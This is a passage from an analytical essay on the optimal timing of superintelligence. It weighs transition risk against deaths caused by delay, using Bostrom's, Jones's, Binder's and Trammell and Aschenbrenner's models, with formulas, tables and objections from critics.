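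The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, but several commenters feared permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If failure were as bad as success is good, the threshold would fall from 97% to just under 49%. Bostrom points to an error in the other direction, since a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with ours) might not kill everyone. The tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

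### Waiting for a safer launch

Almost no one who wants a safeguard proposes never building advanced AI. The developer in the opening case wants to delay for a year. Bostrom's second model covers such temporary delays by letting safety research reduce the transition risk, which is the one-off chance that introducing very advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe (he counts only extinction).

Say the risk currently stands at $P$ and falls by a fixed fraction each year, at a continuous rate $r$. (A fall of 10% a year gives an $r$ of about 0.105.) Waiting a little longer has two effects:

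- The transition risk falls at a rate of $rP$ a year.
- People die at a rate of $m_0$ a year. Those deaths only count against waiting if the launch would have gone well, which has a probability of $1-P$.

So waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as $rP$ is greater than $m_0(1-P)$. Bostrom's exact formula includes a small correction for the deaths that would still happen after a successful launch, and waiting stops being worthwhile when

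$$P = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

He sets $m_0$ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. With safety progress of 10% a year, the formula gives 18.6% as the risk at which to launch. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, while at 5% it is best to launch immediately.

The waits below are from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

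| Yearly fall in risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Launch once risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

Waits are short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. The long waits are in between, when the starting risk is high. (One published value looks like a slip. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table repeats the 14.3 years from the neighbouring column, but the formula gives about 31.)

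The extinction risks in the last column are more alarming than the waits. With progress of 1% a year, the best policy for people now alive is to launch at a 69% risk of extinction, because most of them would die before the risk fell much further.

### The break-even for a one-year delay

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for judging a short delay. A constant rate of 2.5% would give people 40 more years on average, but real death rates start low and climb with age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the people alive. At a rate of 2.5%, more than three times as many people would die in the first year of delay.

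With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, putting 0.75% into the formula lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat lower, perhaps nine or ten years, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. A starting risk of 5% would still favour launching now.

The actual death rate also gives a break-even risk reduction, the smallest cut in transition risk that would justify a given delay. Suppose a successful launch would prevent every death from then on, and a safeguard delays it by a year. During that year, 62 million people die whom a successful launch would have saved. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of everyone alive, or about 82 million lives, on average. If every life counts equally, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than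 about 0.75 percentage points.

Superintelligence wouldn't prevent every death in its first year, and the share it would prevent is hard to estimate. If it prevented a tenth of those deaths, 6.2 million people would die because of the delay, and the break-even reduction in risk would fall to 0.075 percentage points.

The sacrifice rule puts forgone lives on the cost side. With a disproportion factor of 10, it requires the developer to accept the delay unless the delay forgoes more than ten times as many lives as it saves. This divides each break-even by ten.

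| | AI prevents every death | AI prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Lives forgone in a one-year delay | 62 million | 6.2 million |
| Break-even with lives counted equally | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Break-even with a factor of 10 | 0.075 points | 0.0075 points |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the sacrifice rule requires a delay that cuts the chance of extinction by about 1 in 13,000. The delay saves about 620,000 lives on average and forgoes 6.2 million. Netting subtracts forgone lives from lives saved before applying the factor, which leaves the break-even at 0.075 percentage points, ignoring any other costs.

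If the transition risk is 10% and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which is more than the 0.75 points required, so the delay passes. If the risk is 5%, the same research lowers it by half a point, which fails if AI would prevent every death but passes easily if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. With a disproportion factor of 10, the delay passes in all of these cases, so the choice of factor can matter more than the argument about AI.

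(The break-even is slightly lower when the transition risk is high, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a 20% risk it is about 0.6 points instead of 0.75.)

These figures are for a worldwide delay to superintelligence. If one developer waits while a rival launches on the original date, few people die because of the delay, but it doesn't reduce the risk much either.

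### Why longer lives hardly change the answer

The case for hurrying would seem to get stronger as the benefit grows. If a successful launch gives people 14,000 more years instead of 1,400, anyone who dies the day before loses ten times as much.

But everyone killed by a failed launch also loses ten times as much. In the break-even calculation, the length of a future life multiplies both the 62 million lives forgone and the lives saved by a lower extinction risk, so it cancels out. It nearly cancels out in Bostrom's timing formula too. With safety progress of 10% a year, launching becomes the better choice in his model once the risk falls to 18.6%. Making future lifespans ten times longer raises that threshold to 19.1%, and making them infinite raises it only to 19.2%.

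Some commenters complained that 1,400 years was an arbitrary choice, and one thought that a million years would have favored immediate launch in nearly every case. That is true of the first model, where an infinitely long life justifies any risk short of certain extinction, but not of the second, because someone who might live for a million years has strong reason to delay the launch a few years to make it safer.

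The case for delay is stronger if AI adds fewer years to each life it saves. Suppose it cures diseases without slowing ageing, and the average patient it saves lives ten more years. A year's delay would then deprive 62 million people of ten years each, while extinction would deprive everyone alive of about 40. Measured in years of life, the break-even falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.19, even if AI would save all 62 million.

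The death rate matters far more to the case for waiting than the number of extra years of life AI might bring. If fewer people were dying, waiting would do less harm. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year wait would then harm people about as much as a wait of less than ten years at present death rates.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence, and one commenter thought this was the most glaring omission in an otherwise exhaustive paper. Others asked about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a good reason to wait longer. But he thought technical progress on longevity had been slow, and that few people would choose to be frozen even if cryonics worked. Medicine can also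 improve without superintelligence. Weaker AI systems are already helping with drug discovery, and a safeguard that left them running would forgo less of the benefit.

### Discounting and risk aversion

Bostrom then allows for people caring less about years further in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 future years are worth about 33 years lived now, and 40 future years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary one, rather than 35 times as much. The highest tolerable risk in the launch-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%.

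Discounting can also lengthen the wait. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, it changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. If progress is 50% a year, it makes no visible difference to the 3.9-year wait.

If life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, the recommended wait again falls from 29 years to zero. But quality of life, like lifespan, has a limited effect. With discounting at 3% and progress of 10% a year, people should wait at any risk above 34%, however good life after the launch would be.

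Bostrom also models risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately, though the simple models value accepting and declining it equally. He therefore gives each extra year less value than the one before, using a standard formula in which value grows as the 0.74th power of lifespan. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much. With a starting risk of 20%, progress of 10% a year, and the same 3% discount rate and better quality of life as before, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 1.1 years.

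The exponent is typical of research in health economics, but it implies a fairly high tolerance for risk. With this exponent, someone with 40 years left would accept a coin flip between immediate death and another 102 years. Many people would probably refuse that bet, and if most would, Bostrom's model should assume more risk aversion.

### Pausing once the system exists

The discussion so far has assumed that safety progress is steady. Bostrom thinks it would come in a burst once researchers had the finished system, because they could examine it directly and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall".

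In his main illustration, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Whether the risk is 20% or 50% when the system becomes ready, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two periods of fastest decline. The pause reduces a 20% risk to about 10% and a 50% risk to about 26% before launch.

Bostrom also considers letting people speed up the work that leads to the finished system. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk today is 20%. The best plan in the model, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get to the finished system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. This brings the launch forward by nine years and makes extinction about two percentage points more likely than letting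 the ten years pass and then pausing for 3.6 months.

I would be odd to treat this as evidence about real AI projects, since Bostrom chose the rates of progress by hand.

In the model, the burst is also the same size whether researchers have prepared for ten years or not at all. If earlier work on weaker systems teaches them where to look, hurrying would shrink the burst and so weaken the case for hurrying.

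Bostrom's last addition is testing. Developers don't know the risk at the start, so they treat seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely. Each time safety work lowers the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

Even tests this weak are useful. In the illustration above, developers wait an average of 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk is 1%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Across all seven values, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because developers no longer hold back systems that keep passing. The best plan therefore specifies what evidence would end the delay,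 rather than a fixed date. Bostrom points out that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

Real pauses also have side effects that the models leave out. Bostrom lists more than a dozen, including work moving to less careful countries, military projects continuing under an exemption, and computing power building up during the pause and causing a sudden jump when it ends. He is least worried about a pause in which a leading developer uses up its own head start, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer, but it could also become permanent by default.

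### Wealth against extinction

People expect AI to bring faster economic growth as well as longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for that growth. In the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using AI makes people 10% richer and carries a fixed chance of ending the world.

Jones measures the loss using the value of a year of life, which in the United States is about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss from another year of AI is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. The gain is 10%, so starting is worthwhile. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Continuing is no longer worthwhile once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption,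 because the expected loss then equals the 10% gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents with a number, $\gamma$.

- With $\gamma = 1$, the value of life rises slowly. Society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- With $\gamma = 2$, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.
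- If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, it shouldn't start at all in either case.

Even infinite wealth justifies little risk when $\gamma$ is 2. On Jones's scale, a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6 units, and a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7. Ordinary growth would gradually provide part of that extra unit anyway. In a second model, where the risk comes all at once, he finds that infinite wealth justifies at most a 7.1% chance of extinction, and growth of 10% a year justifies at most 4.9%.

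The tolerable risk is much higher if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100. With 10% growth, it rises from 4.9% to 29%, and with $\gamma = 3$ it rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". A tenth car adds little for someone who already has nine, but another year of good health doesn't lose its value in the same way.

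A developer applying the test will greatly overstate the sacrifice if it values decades of forgone growth at what an extra dollar is worth to people today, because an extra dollar is worth less to people as they get richer. The value of saving a life doesn't shrink in the same way, so a developer has a much stronger argument if it can show that a safeguard would delay lifesaving medicine than if it can show only that growth would be lost.

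Jones's thresholds, like Bostrom's first model, apply to a choice between using AI now and never using it. A 10% risk of extinction is below his 29% threshold, but waiting a few years for a safer AI could still be better, as Jones acknowledges. He also notes that his calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all his thresholds.

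### What people want besides their own survival

The most common complaint about Bostrom's paper is that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. Commenters said they also want their children to be happy, humanity to continue, and the world they live in to be one they can understand. Some found the person-affecting view sociopathic because it seems to let one generation risk human extinction for its own survival.

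The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes a similar objection and adds the question of consent. He expects that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery analogy looks weaker here, because a heart patient agrees to the operation and its risks don't fall on other people.

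Bostrom replied to the commenters that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out what each part implies is a sensible way to make progress on a complicated question. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which also counts the value of possible future lives. The paper also states that it doesn't support any particular policy.

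Häggström regards that disclaimer as a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He worries that policymakers will take the numbers literally. His criticism is partly fair because the abstract is misleading, though that doesn't make the calculations wrong. The title mentions existing people and the introduction explains the restriction clearly, but Bostrom also writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", which readers will quote without the condition. In one posted version, he wrote that it "becomes clear" that we would live longer if superintelligence came reasonably soon, where another version has "becomes plausible".

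Others think that people now alive deserve all the weight Bostrom gives them, or more. One commenter argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including the parents of those calling for it, and that people now alive count for almost nothing in a theory that includes trillions of possible descendants. He admitted that his case for speed depended largely on the risk being low. Bostrom pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries away. His critics answered that governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that people can care less about the future and still care a great deal whether humanity has one.

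A small amount of concern for future generations changes the result considerably. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best choice for people now alive in Bostrom's undiscounted timing model is to launch after about nine years, at a 32% risk of extinction, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. One commenter suggested considering what would happen if they gave up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations. They could then wait about 22 years and the risk would fall to 16%, which could seem a good trade even to someone who thinks future people matter less than present ones.

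### Old and young, sick and healthy

The break-even of 0.75 points is an average over people whose interests differ widely. Each person's break-even is roughly their chance of dying during the delay. For a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, this is about 0.07% for a one-year delay, so the delay is in their interest if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 points. For a patient with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year, it would have to cut the risk by about ten points. A one-year delay that cuts the risk by one point is therefore in the 20-year-old's interest but against the patient's.

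Either choice therefore shifts risk from one group to another. Launching early exposes young people to a danger they could have avoided by waiting, while launching late leaves old and sick people to die of the conditions they already have. A total that counts every life equally doesn't show who bears the risk, just as the net figure for passenger-side airbags didn't show that they had killed children.

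Deaths are concentrated among the old and sick, so most people's chance of dying in a given year is below the average. A vote of the kind Häggström wants would therefore probably favour longer delays than a count of lives would, even if everyone voted selfishly. The losing minority would be the old and sick, who have the most at stake.

Bostrom leans towards giving priority to the old and sick. He argues that superintelligence should come sooner on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for those who are worse off. People who are ill, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and many of them can't wait for better odds. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Jones's model has a similar implication for money, since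 extra consumption is worth most to those who have least.

The old have fewer years left, but it isn't obvious that they are worse off, because they have already lived longer. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, so that dying earlier is a misfortune and living longer adds little. This view would favour the young and make much longer delays worthwhile. He rejects it because he thinks life seems complete in old age mainly when old age brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

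Concern for relatives complicates the division between age groups. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for her sake. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

He also worries that if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch may never happen. His own formula gives some reassurance, because the best moment to launch depends on how low the risk has fallen. Even a very patient group would eventually find the risk low enough to launch if safety research kept making progress. If progress stalled before then, the healthy could go on waiting indefinitely, to the detriment of the sick.

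## Other existential risks and future generations

That dispute about the old and the young covers only people alive today, as do the break-evens so far. Bostrom's best-known argument about delay includes everyone who might ever live, and it leads to very different advice.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with the stars that nobody is using. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10 trillion of them. If each could support 10 billion people, there would be room for $10^{23}$ people at a time. Counting a life as about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars forgoes more than 10 trillion possible lives. (If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about $10^{29}$ a second.)

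Bostrom still concludes that a utilitarian who counts possible people should put safety ahead of speed, because a delay forgoes only the first few of those lives and an existential catastrophe would forgo all of them. He says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He doesn't show the working, but it is easy to rebuild. Say the future lasts $T$ years if it goes well, each year is equally valuable, and the chance of getting there is $P$. A delay of $d$ years shortens the future to $T-d$, since the stars burn out on schedule whether or not anyone uses them. A one-point cut in risk then breaks even with the delay when

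$$(P+0.01)(T-d) = PT \quad \text{or} \quad d = \frac{0.01}{P+0.01}\,T$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. If $T$ is one billion years and $P$ is 99%, $d$ is exactly 10 million years. If $P$ is 50%, $d$ rises to 19.6 million years. So the figure is correct or, if anything, too low.

With future generations included, the same calculation implies that a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by about one in a billion. When only people now alive were counted, the break-even reduction was 0.75 percentage points, over seven million times as much. At one in a billion, the disproportion factor hardly matters, because nobody could tell whether a safeguard had cut the risk by one part in a billion or one part in ten billion.

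The answer depends on $T$. Reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about 1% of humanity's future, or a century if humanity can expect only another 10,000 years. Discounting the future also shortens the justified delay. Bostrom allows for "some degree" of discounting, but at 1% a year the entire future is worth only 100 years of the present, so the same reduction justifies a delay of about one year. At 0.001% a year, it justifies a delay of a thousand years.

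Two downsides of a safeguard don't shrink on this view. The first is the chance that a pause never ends. If a pause has a 1% chance of becoming a permanent ban, and humanity can't reach most of its potential without the banned technology, the pause adds about a percentage point of existential risk. It is then worth having only if it reduces the transition risk by more than that. The second is any rise in existential risk from other sources while AI is delayed, since a percentage point of extinction risk from a pandemic is exactly as bad as a point from AI.

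### Counting present people and possible people

The impersonal view is controversial, and in his 2003 paper Bostrom also works out what follows without it. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who exist, not because it prevents further lives. This view mostly leaves future people out of the calculation, because a policy does not make people worse off if they would not have existed without it. A large change in policy alters who meets whom and when they conceive, so a century later the world contains different individuals.

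If nobody now alive will live long enough to see space colonized, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom put extinction in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, as a very important concern that doesn't dominate all others. If there is a real chance of extending lives indefinitely, present people have to balance speed against safety, a problem he modeled in 2026.

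Counting future people can tip this balance even if the count doesn't extend billions of years ahead. If someone counts the 8.2 billion people now alive and ten times as many later ones, the 62 million deaths in a year of delay are weighed against about 90 billion lives, and the break-even falls from 0.75 percentage points to about 0.07.

The strength of each of the critics' objections also depends on the choice of view. Patients who die during a delay count heavily on the person-affecting view. They count for almost nothing on the impersonal view, and the serious objection there is that delay leaves other existential risks unaddressed.

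### Waiting while other risks continue

How long should humanity wait if survival is all that matters? Damon Binder published a simple model of this in 2021, which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists among its predecessors. Let $h$ be the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and let $p$ be the transition risk, which falls as safety research goes on. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends the background risk. After a wait of $t$ years, the chance of coming through both dangers is

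$$e^{-ht}(1-p)$$

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Waiting a little longer helps as long as the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks, so the best time to launch is when

$$\text{yearly fall in } p = h(1-p)$$

The condition closely resembles the one in Bostrom's 2026 model, but uses the yearly risk of human extinction instead of an individual's yearly risk of death.

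If $p$ falls at a continuous rate $r$, the yearly fall is $rp$, and the rule is to launch once $p$ drops to $h/(h+r)$. The percentages below are the overall chance of survival, assuming a transition risk of 10% and an $r$ of 0.1, which is a fall of about 9.5% a year.

| | $h$ = 0.1% a year | $h$ = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Best wait | 23 years: 96.7% | 1 year: 90.0% |
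| Wait with a factor of 10 | 46 years: 95.4% | 23 years: 78.6% |

Waiting is clearly worthwhile if the background risk is 0.1%. At 1% it is barely worthwhile, and above about 1.1% it is best to launch immediately.

The last row applies the disproportion factor by multiplying each cut in transition risk by 10 and leaving the background risk as it is. In the right-hand column, this supposedly safer policy lowers humanity's chance of survival by more than 11 percentage points. In the left-hand column, waiting twice as long as necessary lowers it by only 1.3 points. Multiplying one risk by 10 is equivalent to treating the other as a tenth of its real size. For a solvent plant, the factor gave safety extra weight against money, but here it gives one risk to humanity's survival extra weight against another.

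If safety research stalls completely, the model recommends launching at once, even at a 99% risk of extinction, because a constant background risk is certain to destroy humanity eventually and any gamble is better than that. This strange result shouldn't be taken as advice, but it shows how heavily the model's recommendation depends on assuming a constant $h$.

Binder also noticed that governments may not use humanity's $h$. A state that fears nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1%, and so accept a transition risk of 9%, when humanity as a whole would do better to wait until that risk fell to 1%. Safety research that lowers the transition risk from 15% to 9% could then do harm on balance by prompting a launch that would not otherwise have happened.

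### How large is the background risk?

Natural causes contribute very little to extinction risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bounds their contribution using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 it would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. Using the genus *Homo*'s two million years of survival instead lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

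Survivorship bias is a concern, because a species that died out early could not estimate its own extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If species typically went extinct within a thousand years, the few that survived long enough to date their own fossils would have developed science unusually fast, and would find a record of about a thousand years, not 200,000. In the simplest model, the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, close to 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

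This method can't estimate the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which our ancestors never faced. Estimates of those risks are largely judgement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. He gave one in ten to AI and one in 30 to engineered pandemics. Excluding AI leaves roughly 7% a century, or 0.07% a year.

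The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022, which it describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The median expert gave extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, with 3% for extinction by AI. The median superforecaster gave 1% and 0.38%. Subtracting AI leaves about 0.04% a year for the experts and 0.008% for the superforecasters. (Medians don't strictly subtract, so these are rough.)

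| Estimate | Basis | Yearly risk without AI | Best wait from a 10% transition risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Survival record, natural causes only | under 0.0012% | 68 years or more |
| Superforecasters | Median forecast | 0.008% | 48 years |
| Tournament experts | Median forecast | 0.04% | 32 years |
| Ord | One author's judgement | 0.07% | 27 years |

A risk of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century. None of these estimates is close to that, so they don't support launching almost at once. The choice between them also matters less than their spread suggests. The highest risk is about sixty times the lowest, but it shortens the wait only from 68 years to 27.

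The sharpest disagreement is about biology. Both groups in the tournament thought that biological risks were less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons. The superforecasters gave only a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill even a tenth of humanity by 2100, whereas Ord gave more than 3% to an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe, which is a far higher bar. (His century runs about 20 years longer, which doesn't come close to explaining the gap.)

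Some of the tournament's answers are hard to believe. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that five of 157 forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and ten of 161 did so for extinction by nuclear war. In Binder's model, a background risk of zero means humanity should wait forever.

For people now alive, existential risks other than AI are small compared with the risk of dying from ordinary causes. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 9%, including 2 percentage points from AI. Even if every non-AI catastrophe killed everyone, these risks would add only about 0.09 percentage points a year to the current annual death rate of 0.75%.

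### How much of it AI could remove

Binder's model assumes that AI would end all of the background risk. If AI would end only half of it, a delay forgoes only that reduction, since the rest of the risk continues either way. So $h$ in the formula should be only the part of the risk that AI would remove.

Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help avert wars and counter new bioweapons. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that it would also improve humanity's odds of getting safely through other dangerous inventions, such as advanced nanotechnology. The benefit is clearer for pandemics than for war, because a better vaccine helps whoever takes it. Better advice about the consequences of a war helps only if leaders want to avoid one, and some may go to war with a fairly clear idea of the consequences.

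By Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics account for about half of the non-AI risk. Suppose AI would remove 80% of that half and a quarter of the other. It would then remove about half of the non-AI risk, or 0.035 percentage points a year. A one-year delay to superintelligence would therefore lower the chance of survival by 0.035 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the transition risk by more than that, or about 1 in 3,000. A year of research that cut a 10% transition risk by a tenth would lower it by one percentage point, nearly 30 times as much as needed.

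The superforecasters' total would make the forgone protection even smaller, about 0.004 points a year. The 80% and the 25% are guesses, but replacing both with 100% only doubles the answer.

These sums also hold only if the delayed system could end such risks. The model in the opening case does medical research. It might speed up vaccines for an engineered virus, but it can't do much about nuclear war, so a developer that counted the whole 0.07% would overstate the harm of delaying it.

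### Growing out of danger

There is a more general argument that slowing technology makes humanity less safe. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner set it out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They start with state risk, the danger that comes from living with a given level of technology, such as a world with nuclear missiles. If $A$ is the level of technology, $\delta(A)$ the yearly risk at that level and $\dot{A}$ the speed of progress, the total risk over all time is

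$$\int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\, dA$$

Because speed is in the denominator, faster progress means less time at each level and therefore less total risk, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. The exception is a world where the risk never falls towards zero. Catastrophe is then certain at any speed, so faster progress does not make it more likely.

Stopping is the worst policy in this model, because humanity stays at its present level of risk until a catastrophe happens. Going back would be no better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repeats one would presumably end in catastrophe.

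They argue that the risk eventually falls because safety is a luxury. As in Jones's model, richer people will give up more consumption to stay alive. The yearly risk rises, peaks and declines, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists draw for pollution. This requires extra consumption to lose its value fairly quickly as people get richer ($\gamma$ above 1 in Jones's notation). Otherwise even a well-run society never spends enough on safety, and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

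In their simulation, the risk is 0.1% a year today, a figure chosen to match the 2007 Stern review of climate economics. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead skips the risk of those years and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

That number is rather small, which makes it useful for judging AI safeguards. It implies that delaying all technology for a year would add about 0.07 points of risk. A safeguard that delays one technology by a year and lowers the transition risk by a tenth of a point would still reduce total risk, even if it delayed every other technology as well.

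The argument is also weaker when applied to one part of technology rather than all of it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve at their old pace, and survival, which had been possible, becomes impossible. Slowing only the dangerous technology, which is roughly what most AI safeguards are meant to do, would have the opposite effect.

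### Risks that come from the change itself

Reaching advanced AI sooner could shorten the time we are exposed to other existential risks, but going faster is unlikely to make the transition to advanced AI itself any safer.

For this kind of risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that faster progress can raise or lower the total risk, depending on $\zeta$, which measures how steeply the danger rises with the pace of progress. At $\zeta = 1$, doing two risky experiments at once is exactly as dangerous as doing them in turn, so speed doesn't change the total. Jones's models use this value. Faster progress adds risk if $\zeta$ is above 1 and reduces it if $\zeta$ is below 1. This threshold rises once society is making sacrifices for safety, to 5 with the values in their simulation. But in that simulation the sacrifices don't begin for another 25 years, so the threshold today is still 1.

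Their result assumes good policy, and they note that it is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. Faster growth helps partly because it brings strict regulation sooner. They mention Andreessen's manifesto as an example of a view their paper doesn't support.

The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) took this to mean that pausing doesn't reduce danger and that speed is the only way to limit exposure. That goes well beyond the paper, which says, in a passage 2PM itself quotes, that faster growth can increase transition risk and that the safest rate may be finite. A rate above zero could still be slower than today's, and delaying one model by a year is far from stopping growth.

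In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a reader objected that the argument for speed probably fails if the peak of risk ahead is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. In the model, however, crossing even a high peak quickly is better than crossing it slowly. The objection works if the peak is a one-off transition, because going faster then leaves less time to prepare without shortening the exposure. The reader also pointed out that most people who worry about existential risk want to spend a larger share of resources on safety at a given rate of growth, which the argument doesn't address.

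Another option is to develop superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, so that it can help manage them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that this leaves less time to solve alignment, which could cancel or outweigh the benefit. It favors delaying the other technologies as well as AI, so that the world doesn't become more dangerous while we wait for safer AI. But slowing several technologies at once may not be possible.

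### More danger before less

Advanced AI may raise the background risk before it lowers it. Bostrom expects that if the death rate changes sharply around the time superintelligence becomes possible, it will probably rise. Specialised systems could control swarms of drones, spread the ability to make new bioweapons, or raise the stakes between rival states until one starts a war. These dangers could arrive before new medicines, which must get through trials. Similarly, the hacking ability that led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos Preview came before the repairs, and thousands of reported flaws are still unfixed.

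*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar but more pessimistic conclusion. If transformative AI runs the economy and does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth raises the yearly chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is above 1, a planner should tolerate very little of that risk, however fast the economy grows.

A temporary rise in risk doesn't automatically count in favour of delay. Suppose the background risk is 0.05% a year, and new AI systems triple it for five years before better ones bring it down to 0.01%. Delaying the whole sequence by a year postpones the five years of higher risk but doesn't shorten them. Up to any fixed date after the risk has fallen, the delay adds one year at 0.05% and removes one at 0.01%. It therefore raises the total risk by about 0.04 percentage points, just as it would if AI had lowered the risk immediately.

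The delay is worthwhile only if people use the year to make the bad period shorter or less dangerous. In this example, the five years add half a percentage point of risk, so removing a tenth of that, perhaps by stockpiling vaccines or repairing software, would lower the risk by 0.05 points, just enough to make up for the delay. A use restriction can do better. If a model refuses to help engineer a virus but still helps design a vaccine, it lowers the peak risk without postponing the period that follows.

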